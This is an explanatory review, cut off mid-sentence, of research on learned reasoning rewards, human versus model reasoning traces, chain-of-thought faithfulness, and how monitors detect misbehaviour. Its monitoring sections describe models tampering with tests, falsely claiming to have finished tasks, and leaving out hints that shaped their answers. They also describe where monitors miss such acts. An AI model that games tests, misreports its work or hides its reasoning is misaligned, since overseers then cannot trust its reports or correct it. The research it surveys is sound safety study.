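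To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, they planted one error in each of a set of correct maths solutions and left the final answer unchanged. They predicted that the error was where the reward fell most sharply. The best result came from Llama3.1-8B with interval rewards, where the prediction was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time. Chance would have given 56%, because seven tokens either way covers much of a short solution. The dense reward for the same model beat chance by more, with predictions within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

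These errors were easier to find than most because Fanconi and colleagues planted them by changing numbers and operators, and had trained the classifier on solutions damaged in the same ways. They give only examples of how the method handles mistakes that models make on their own. The method also always marks some part of a solution as wrong, even when the solution is correct. ProcessBench, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses, would be a harder test because it includes fully correct solutions as well as ones with the first error marked.

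### Does this recover how experts reason?

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes R-AIRL as inferring "the underlying process-level reward" from experts' chains of thought. The abstract of *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger claim, that the approach can "recover a reusable intermediate reasoning step". The experiments support the claim of reusability better than the claim of recovery.

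Among the expert examples, only the GSM8K solutions came from human writers, and those are finished solutions, not recorded thoughts. Language models wrote the medical reasoning, so even a perfect account of what made those traces good would describe how a model explains medicine.

The sorting step matters more. R-AIRL puts the model's own solutions in the positive set when their answers match the expert's, so it uses the same information as an answer checker. When Fanconi and colleagues left this step out for a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, and the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18. Answer matching raised the correlation to 0.47, and adding damaged copies raised it to 0.54. Without answer matching, the classifier learned little from the expert's steps about which reasoning was right. The 2025 version of the method did not sort by answers, and Fanconi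 and colleagues acknowledged that its accuracy could fall short of fine-tuning.

Sorting solutions by their answers can also put bad reasoning in the positive set. The solution in the previous section that counted some course programmes twice and still reached 9 would be in that set with the expert's solution. The damaged copies partly make up for this on GSM8K by teaching the classifier that a right answer can follow a wrong step, but only for the kinds of damage the researchers included.

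The sparse reward trained the best R-AIRL model in six of the nine rows above. It gives one score to a whole solution, so its success can't show that the method has learned what makes individual steps good. The answer checker, which doesn't assess the steps, produced a better model than R-AIRL in all nine rows.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward formula without an outside expert. Its positive examples were the model's own solutions that reached the right answer, and it combined the learned reward with a reward for correct answers. The model's average score on eight tests of maths, science and programming rose by about nine points. A classifier can evidently learn a useful reward by comparing successful attempts with typical ones, whoever wrote them.

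Another reason for caution is that the reward, log(p/q), depends on the negative solutions as much as on the expert's. If the model already checks its units as often as the expert does, checking units earns no reward, however much the expert values it. The reward reflects how good solutions differ from one model's failures at one stage of training. This adds to the general problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

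The 2026 method rePIRL also depends on answers. Wu and colleagues learned a reward for each token from solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. In their main runs, they added this to a much larger reward for correct answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then averaged 41.6% on five maths tests, compared with 38.4% when trained on the correct-answer reward alone. Copying Claude's solutions lowered its score from 30.5% to 25.7%. Another small model, trained on the learned reward alone, still gained 13.6 points on one maths test. However, to keep the training stable, the researchers had taught the classifier behind the learned reward to treat the model's successful solutions as expert ones and only its failures as negative examples.

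### Judging the answer and ignoring the reasoning

Another group of methods works without the expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which needs only questions and expert answers. The model reasons and then answers. A critic, the same language model in a different role, compares the expert's answer with the model's and must either label one as the expert's or declare a tie. The critic never sees the model's reasoning.

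The tie option keeps the critic and the model competing once their answers become hard to tell apart. In one setting, the critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. Random guessing would give it 0.5 on average, so it should call a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%. The model received 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 41.3% to 38.6%.

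| Task and model size | Best method without a checker, other than RARO | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General maths, 7 billion parameters | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The method is meant for tasks like poetry, where no program can check the result. The preferences here, though, come from another language model, GPT-5.

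The first task is a version of the game that Wurgaft and colleagues used in their think-aloud study. Cai and colleagues report that their model learned to try combinations, notice when a result was too high and go back, much as people do when they talk through the game. The expert answers contained no searching, so the model could not have copied this from them, and a model fine-tuned on those answers did not search. Reasoning that looks human can therefore come from practice at getting answers right, combined with what the model learned from its original training text, so the resemblance is not evidence that training has recovered an expert's process.

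By October 2026 this approach could match answer checkers on some tasks. Bou and colleagues used a separate judge that could be much larger than the model in training. The judge reads one answer at a time, and its estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer is the reward. On multiplying four-digit numbers, the model reached 94.9%, compared with 93.8% for training with a checker and 0.5% for fine-tuning on the answers. On a programming puzzle, increasing the judge's size from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the model's score from 71.8% to 87.8%, slightly above the checker's 85.8%. Fine-tuning was still the best method for working out chemical formulas, at 94.5% against 81.6%.

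This works well for multiplication because each problem has only one right answer. Once the model has learned the format, the judge can tell its answers from the references only by noticing that they are wrong, so a strong enough judge ends up checking whether answers are correct. For open-ended work, the judge may only check whether they are plausible. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write plausible abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. Scientists who saw a real abstract and a generated one picked the wrong one as generated 55% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. The later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as a plausible abstract would, but the model must have invented these findings because it had seen only a title.

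*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker and uses human examples for the qualities it misses. The model fixes faulty programs. If the fixed program passes its tests, the reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix; if it fails, the reward is 0. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, but the fixes stayed as small as human ones. The model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program. Training with the classifier alone did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues concluded that the style of an edit is easier to learn from examples than its correctness, which fits what happened to R-AIRL without answer matching.

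Among these methods, those that take the reasoning as input work best when they are also given whether each answer is correct. None of the methods that work without a checker uses the reasoning as input. Nobody has yet shown that a classifier can learn what good reasoning is from expert steps alone.

### Whether people can inspect the result

No published study appears to have tested whether rewards learned this way make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect. Fanconi and colleagues show solutions with the reward marked on each token, and a teacher could use a sharp drop to decide which line to read first. But they did not test how well people find mistakes with and without the marks. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work. Bou and colleagues informally read a small selection of their model's reasoning and thought it became more specific, and closer to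 the finished abstract, as training went on.

Damani and colleagues' result may be the closest to a practical gain, because small fixes to a program are probably quicker to review than complete rewrites. But the result concerns only the answer. They removed the reasoning from the classifier's input, so the training did not reward the model for reasoning in a way that people could follow.

Scoring every token could make reasoning harder to read. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares reward schemes for a model with half a billion parameters. Versions trained only on step rewards often contradicted themselves even though each line was plausible, so a reader who checked one line at a time could miss the contradictions. Combining step rewards with a reward for the final answer led to fewer serious errors.

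*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has the closest existing test of whether reasoning can be followed. In it, a second model has to predict the answer of a model trained on outcomes from the question and the written reasoning. A study of R-AIRL could use the same test with people in place of the second model, and include mistakes that the reasoning model made by itself.

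## Comparisons of human and model reasoning traces

Training can lead a model to search and backtrack in ways that look human, even without examples of people doing so. To find out how similar human and model reasoning are, researchers give people and models the same problems and compare what the people say with what the models write.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues examined 192,212 traces from 18 sources that they count as models: 16 text models, one audio model and a collection of edited traces for image problems. The first version, from November 2025, also had 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. For the revised version, 236 people produced 1,346 traces on 30 new problems, and 15 of the text models each solved the same 30.

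Ten of the problems are maths stories with a definite answer. Another ten describe a difficulty, such as a close friend taking a day or two to answer texts, and ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. The last ten are case analyses, which the researchers call ill-structured because they involve several people's interests and have no clear goal or set method.

### Labelling the elements of reasoning

Kargupta and colleagues collected 28 "cognitive elements" from decades of psychology research, sorted them into four groups, and illustrated them with the example of a child building a Lego spaceship.

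| Group | Elements | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 4 | Properties of all valid reasoning | Logical coherence: not believing both that a wing is stable and that it will collapse |
| Meta-cognitive controls | 5 | Choosing and monitoring an approach | Evaluation: asking whether the build is going too slowly |
| Representations | 7 | Ways of organising information | Hierarchical organisation: dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit |
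| Operations | 12 | Steps that build, check or change a representation | Verification: testing whether two bricks connect |

GPT-4.1 labelled the traces. For each element, it marked the passages where the element appeared and scored the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers had refined its instructions on a pilot set that two people also labelled.

Longer traces contain more elements, and the models' traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326 for people. The researchers therefore adjusted each score:

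adjusted score = score × log 368 / log w

where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median for all traces. A score of 2 becomes 1.79 in a trace of 744 words and 2.09 in one of 285 words.

To represent order, they turned each trace into a graph whose links show whether one element's passage follows another's, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. If a model checks a sum partway through a long calculation, for example, the calculation contains the check. They then summarised many graphs as a single order of up to seven elements. The typical order starts with the element that most often comes first, then repeatedly follows the most common link. The successful order instead follows the links most strongly associated with right answers, measured by

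ln[P(link and right) / (P(link) × P(right))] / −ln P(link and right)

A link's score is 0 when the link and success are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Suppose a link appears in 40% of traces, half of all traces succeed, and 30% both contain the link and succeed. If the two were unrelated, only 20% of traces would have both, so the link scores 0.34. The links in an order can come from different traces, so there may be no single trace that follows the whole order.

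### Differences between people and models

Thirteen of the 16 text models made meaningful use of at least 25 elements. On the 30 shared problems, the models' traces contained every element that people used, and 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. This is partly because people leave practised steps unsaid. In the larger comparison, hierarchical organisation averaged 0.34 in people and 0.90 in models. The first version of the research had instead concluded that people nest ideas in hierarchies while models mostly work forward one step at a time.

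Self-awareness and awareness of context were more common in people than in models. This difference is hard to interpret because someone who treats a problem as another person's has less reason to mention their own feelings, whatever their method of reasoning. In the problem about the friend, one participant said that the delays hurt because "timely texting is important to me", which GPT-4.1 labelled as self-awareness. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, also diagnosed mismatched communication styles, but wrote about the situation "the user described".

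A clearer difference appears when the problems lose their structure. The table gives the change in average score from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking a step) | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation (judging overall progress) | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models check themselves mainly when they can recompute an answer, because engineers train them on problems that a program can mark. That is plausible, but people checked less overall, so their scores also had less room to fall.

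Traces with wrong answers also differed between people and models. In people, logical coherence averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. In models, it averaged 1.94 for right answers and dropped by less than 0.2 for wrong ones. People who were failing also tended to say so, remarking that they weren't good at this type of problem. The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that human speech follows the thinking and becomes incoherent when the thinking does, while a language model may write locally consistent text by default. A reader who relies on a trace's coherence will therefore miss many of a model's failures.

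Verification is a more useful sign for readers to look for. It averaged 0.79 in the models' successful traces and 0.21 in their unsuccessful ones, a bigger gap than in people. But these averages imply that only about 90 of the 450 model traces were wrong, which is a small sample. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers by comparing them with a reference answer. It may have marked down some spoken answers because they rambled, which would exaggerate the link between incoherence and failure in people.

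### Telling models where to start

On the large set of problems, models often began building a solution before working out what mattered in the problem. Forward chaining, or reasoning from known facts towards an answer, came first in 36% of their traces on problems with a fixed procedure and 45% on diagnosis problems. The successful order began with selective attention, or picking out the relevant details. With the slow-texting friend, this might mean noticing that they are attentive in person before proposing a cause. Psychologists have found a similar difference between experts, who first look for a problem's underlying principles, and novices, who start from its surface features. But on the 30 shared problems, the successful order for maths stories started with forward chaining in both people and models.

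Kargupta and colleagues then tested whether models would do better if told to follow the successful order. For each type of problem, they gave this order to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote instructions for carrying out each element. They put these instructions before each problem and tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

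| Models, ranked by accuracy without guidance | All problems | Ill-structured problems |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +5.3 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Bottom five | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The top five models, which included three Qwen3 models, gained the most on dilemmas (18.8 points). The weakest models lost accuracy overall (13.1 points for DeepScaleR-1.5B), perhaps because following a plan with several phases is itself hard.

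The researchers concluded that capable models have useful elements of reasoning that they don't use without help. The gains support this, but may have little to do with the order of the elements. The experiment compared guidance only with no guidance, so any long and sensible set of instructions might have worked as well. The instructions for dilemmas were 1,215 words long and included identifying the central conflict and the people affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution, so the instructions may have led models towards answers like the ones the judge compared them with. Testing the same elements in a shuffled order would help show whether the order matters.

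### Models that imitate students

A model could also imitate a particular person's thinking more closely if asked to. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested this with 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. They gave the model only the student's previous remark in one condition, and added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback in the other.

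Real students' remarks were shorter and more fragmented than the model's. After one student said "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay things out step by step and reconstructed the whole problem. After another said they wanted the second hint, the model explained how to get from moles of hydrogen to moles of glucose.

Borchers and colleagues measured how close two remarks were in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. The model's remarks scored 0.16 against what the students said next when it had little context, and 0.19 when it had more. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how alike two students' remarks would be at the same point. The coherence measure, which compares remarks with what came before them, is more informative because it includes a human baseline. The model's remarks scored higher than the students' own on this measure, by 0.22 with little context and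 0.44 with more, so the extra context made the model less like a student in this respect.

The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of steps right, but it estimated their average probability of success at 69%, and at 83% with the fuller context. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps they would get right.

The prompts were deliberately minimal and did not describe how novices talk, so these results show what the model does by default. Borchers and colleagues thought that a faithful imitation would probably require fine-tuning on real think-aloud recordings. They also pointed out that people's limited working memory produces pauses and unfinished sentences, while a model has no such limit. A model can also refer back to everything it has written, which a speaker cannot do with spoken words. Even if a person and a model followed the same steps, their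 traces would probably look different.

### Checks that change nothing

Counting how often a model checks its work doesn't show whether the checks help. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined this in DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* They split the solutions into 277,534 steps at paragraph breaks and sorted the steps into 17 categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. They labelled 9,841 steps themselves and used a language model to label the rest. The categories come from studies of human thinking, but the researchers used them only to describe the text, not to make claims about the mechanisms inside the model.

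Their reflection group has four categories:

- **Self-monitoring** looks for errors in the work so far.
- **Causal attribution** asks why something went wrong.
- **Counterfactual thinking** asks what would have happened under other conditions.
- **Strategy regulation** changes the approach as a result.

In one geometry solution, the model detected that it had calculated an area of 81 for a whole triangle but 288 for part of it. It traced the contradiction to its use of coordinates meant only for drawing the figure, and started again. This was unusual. Most reflection stopped at self-monitoring, and many solutions restarted without identifying the error.

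Models of this kind often double-check after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by fixing their format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut the text off after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to reflect in the three deeper ways. It got 43 right. This is a large improvement, but a request to explain a failure may reveal to the model that it has failed. The experiment also used only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong.

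Some patterns in the text did distinguish successful solutions from unsuccessful ones. Successful solutions restated earlier results more often, which may help a model keep track of a long argument. Unsuccessful solutions introduced guesses and analogies later than successful ones did. In one unsuccessful solution, the model appealed to "references I found" about Sudoku grids, provisionally accepted a formula, and settled on a wrong answer. A reader could learn to watch for late guesses, but might have to learn different warning signs for each model. In the newer MiniMax-M2, guesses came no later in wrong solutions than in right ones, and self-monitoring was associated with right answers.

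### Reasoning length and thinking time

Researchers can compare human and model reasoning without labelling the text by measuring how much work each problem takes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues found that the length of a model's chain of thought predicted how long people took to respond. The preprint covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in November 2025 covered seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least work for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

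Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report a correlation of 0.97 between the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and people's average time across the seven kinds of task. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The lower figure is the better test, because seven averages can correlate for many reasons, including how much there is to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for question length and still finds a clear relationship for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

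Vankov and colleagues questioned what the match between human response times and the length of model traces means. They found that models wrote lengthy traces even for 2 + 2, and suggested that the length might reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang responded with finer comparisons in arithmetic. People took significantly longer over sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning showed the same pattern, which would be surprising if the model were merely wordy. Hu and Wang also found that changing the effort setting did not affect the match with human times. But this was a weak test, because the setting barely altered how much the models wrote about arithmetic.

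The match doesn't extend to every task. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, o4-mini wrote more about the items that took people longer, but the results did not support a general correspondence between reasoning models and people.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that people and models use the same process. A pupil who subtracts by borrowing and a program that counts up one at a time might both take longer on harder problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which studies decisions about moderating online content, acknowledges this limit of its own correlations. De Varda and Fedorenko, who led the MIT research, told MIT News that models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in words. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*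 (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that the text may not be faithful to what happens inside the model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by changing the written steps.

The form of a trace can reveal little, as shown by earlier work that Hu and Wang cite. In that work, Hu and colleagues studied models that had learned to reason by copying the traces of models trained with reinforcement learning. These models still wrote long, step-by-step solutions, but the average correlation between the length of their solutions and the time people took was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had copied.

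## Tests of whether a model's written steps drive its answer

A language model can write steps that look like a person's working without using them to reach its answer. To test for this, some researchers change the question or the written steps and check whether the answer changes. Others examine the computation inside the model and compare it with the written steps. Examining the computation can reveal the model's actual procedure, but so far it has mostly worked on short examples.

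### Changing the question or the steps

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always the same letter. They checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it, and concluded that the models' explanations were systematically unfaithful. The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, in which shoppers never mentioned that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice.

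Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the steps instead. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written step.

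This dependence varied a lot between tasks. The written reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of problems in three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from extra time to compute. Larger models generally relied less on their written steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later found that answers depend more on the written reasoning when a model splits a question into subquestions.

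### What a missing hint shows

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length. When DeepSeek-R1 used a hint, it mentioned the hint 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model, but with different questions, hints and ways of judging what counts as a mention. The judging method alone makes a large difference. Across all the models in that study, one method found that 69.7% of traces acknowledged the hint and another found 82.6%.

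These rates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than other models, though the rates varied widely between types of hint. The rates also depend on whether the reasoning trace or the final answer is checked. In a rough keyword count, *Lie to Me* found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

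Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation has to omit something. As in earlier work, the small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. Replacing these supposedly unfaithful chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had contributed to those answers.

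They also found that a hint can act through text that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to choose B. A reader who sees only the arguments learns part of why the model chose B, but not that the professor's opinion prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is less convincing. They sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For one model, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains when the hint was a professor's opinion. But a model that mentions a hint only 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains (1 − 0.85¹⁶), and someone checking an answer usually has only the chain that came with it. More samples also made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached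 to the question, so in those cases the models almost never mentioned it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An analysis of addition shows how far a model's explanation can differ from its method. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then traced the model's features, which are internal signals that respond to particular concepts, to see which ones had led to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths running side by side:

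| Path | What the features represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | About 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the researchers found the two paths instead of the carrying that the model described.

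The researchers also tested the last-digit path by changing it. The same feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a volume published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the last digit.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. This is plausible because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting how people explain a sum, and nothing in that training compares the explanation with the model's own method. An explanation learned from human text can therefore describe a correct way to do the sum that differs from how the model did it.

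A teacher would find nothing wrong with the explanation, and even a wrong answer might not show that the model had used a different method. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would the model if its rough estimate were 88 instead of 92. Teachers have the same difficulty with subtraction bugs, but here researchers can look inside the model.

The example is limited because the model explained itself only after answering. Like the shoppers, it was asked about something it had already done. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach 95.

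Anthropic also studied a case in which the model wrote its steps before its answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, by 5. A user had suggested that the result was 4, and the model worked backwards from this, giving the cosine as 0.8 because 0.8 × 5 is 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the intermediate step changed to match. But when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the step it described, finding the square root of 64. The same model can therefore write both faithful and unfaithful steps, and they may look equally sound to a reader.

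The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and in 2025 it took a few hours to understand the trace of even a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also chose examples where the method worked well. Their results show that a model's explanation can differ from the computation behind its answer, but not how often this happens.

### Training on the wrong traces

If written steps help a model because of what they mean, training it on steps for the wrong problem should make it perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

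The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The trace records each square that A\* adds to its list of squares to explore and each square it finishes exploring. Each line has an exact meaning, so a program could check whether a model's trace was a valid search that led to the path the model gave.

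Some models learned from mazes with correct paths and correct traces, while others learned from the same mazes and paths but with each trace swapped for one from an unrelated maze. On mazes without loops, the model trained on correct traces found a right path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped traces and 10.0% for a model trained without traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces found a right path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct ones. None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace, even when they found the right path.

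Swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. Further training that rewarded right answers did not restore the traces' meaning. It raised the accuracy of the model that had learned from correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on the random-wall mazes, but the share of its right paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

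A related position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), uses these results to argue against treating such text as thinking. The results are good evidence that a trace can improve answers without meaning anything to a reader, but they don't show that models ignore meaningful traces. When the model trained on correct traces found the right path through a maze without loops, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, so a reader could usually have followed the search to the path. This agreement was weaker on unfamiliar problems. In a separate test on mazes harder than any in training, only about half of the right paths had valid traces.

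Models that already know a language may also behave differently from models trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a model that already knew a language. However, Chandra and colleagues found that a language model did worse when trained on maths solutions that were flawed throughout than when trained on human solutions. Lanham and colleagues found that dots in place of written steps did not help their model, while mistakes inserted into the steps often changed its answers. The content of the steps clearly matters in some models and tasks, so researchers have to test its effect case by case.

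### Readable, faithful and useful

Another reply to this kind of evidence is that an observer may not need an accurate account of the whole computation. Whether they do depends on which property of the text they need.

| Property | Question it answers | Text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a person follow it? | A jumble of English and Chinese |
| Faithful | Does it reflect the computation behind the answer? | Claude's account of carrying the one |
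| Useful to an observer | Does it help predict what the observer wants to know? | A trace of a search through some other maze |

Claude's account of carrying is easy to read. A chain of thought in French may be faithful but useless to an observer who doesn't read French. If a coding model writes that it will cheat on the tests, this warns the observer even if the model leaves out everything else that led to its decision. Text written after a model has settled on an answer can help someone predict that answer, though it may misrepresent how the model reached it.

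### Measuring what a monitor can detect

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to measure usefulness to an observer without first establishing faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. Their monitor is another language model that reads the first one's output. They use three types of evaluation:

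- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process evaluations** use problems that have only a few known solution methods. In one, a particle called a muon travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two millionths of a second, and the solver must find its speed. Experts listed the theorems that could lead to the answer. If a model gets it right, the monitor looks for one of those theorems in its reasoning.
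- **Outcome-property evaluations** use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor has to find signs of this.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 100 runs. A monitor that catches eight of these and correctly clears 81 of the other 90 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 90% of runs but scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25 on average. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend directly on how often a model cheats.

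Tests that use hints must adjust for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options without a hint, picking any given option 25% of the time. When one option is hinted, the model picks it 85% of the time. The hint must therefore account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, of those choices. A monitor gets a full score for catching positive cases if it flags 71% of them. This threshold is lenient because the model in the example follows the hint in 80% of all runs and guesses in the rest, so the hint accounts for 94% of the hinted choices.

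Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how a company could apply the first finding by running a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large one with little reasoning. The company would lose a little capability and pay for more computation, but the model would be easier to monitor.

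More text gives a monitor more to work with, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning can be monitored. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that models' reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder tasks. Guan and colleagues' monitors did badly on some tasks where the model's tools had failed and it pretended to have finished the work. Such a lie needs little reasoning, so the model may leave no sign of it. Human readers may also struggle with a long trace that a language model can read in seconds. Guan and colleagues used only language models as monitors, so they did not measure this difficulty.

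Follow-up questions also improved detection. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. Giving the monitor the model's new chain of thought helped more than giving it only the new answer. Claude gave a false account when asked how it had added 36 and 59, but a follow-up question can still be worth asking if the monitor also sees the reasoning behind the reply.

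### Rewarding reasoning that carries information

If a chain of thought contains no information about what a model will do, no monitor can make up for that. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe this condition using mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

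Take a coding model that either cheats or writes an honest program, after reasoning that either mentions cheating or looks ordinary. The table shows how often each combination might occur:

| Arrangement | Mentions cheating, cheats | Mentions cheating, honest | Looks ordinary, cheats | Looks ordinary, honest | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
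| Matching | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Reversed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always hidden | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

Mutual information measures dependence, regardless of what the words mean. One bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the matching arrangement, reading the reasoning settles whether the program cheats. In the reversed arrangement, it does so only for a reader who knows that the model always does the opposite of what it writes.

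Monitoring requires that a model's written steps drive its answer, but this isn't sufficient. The steps might be in a code that the monitor can't read, or they might reveal which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turned the measure into a reward for a separate stage of training. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair is

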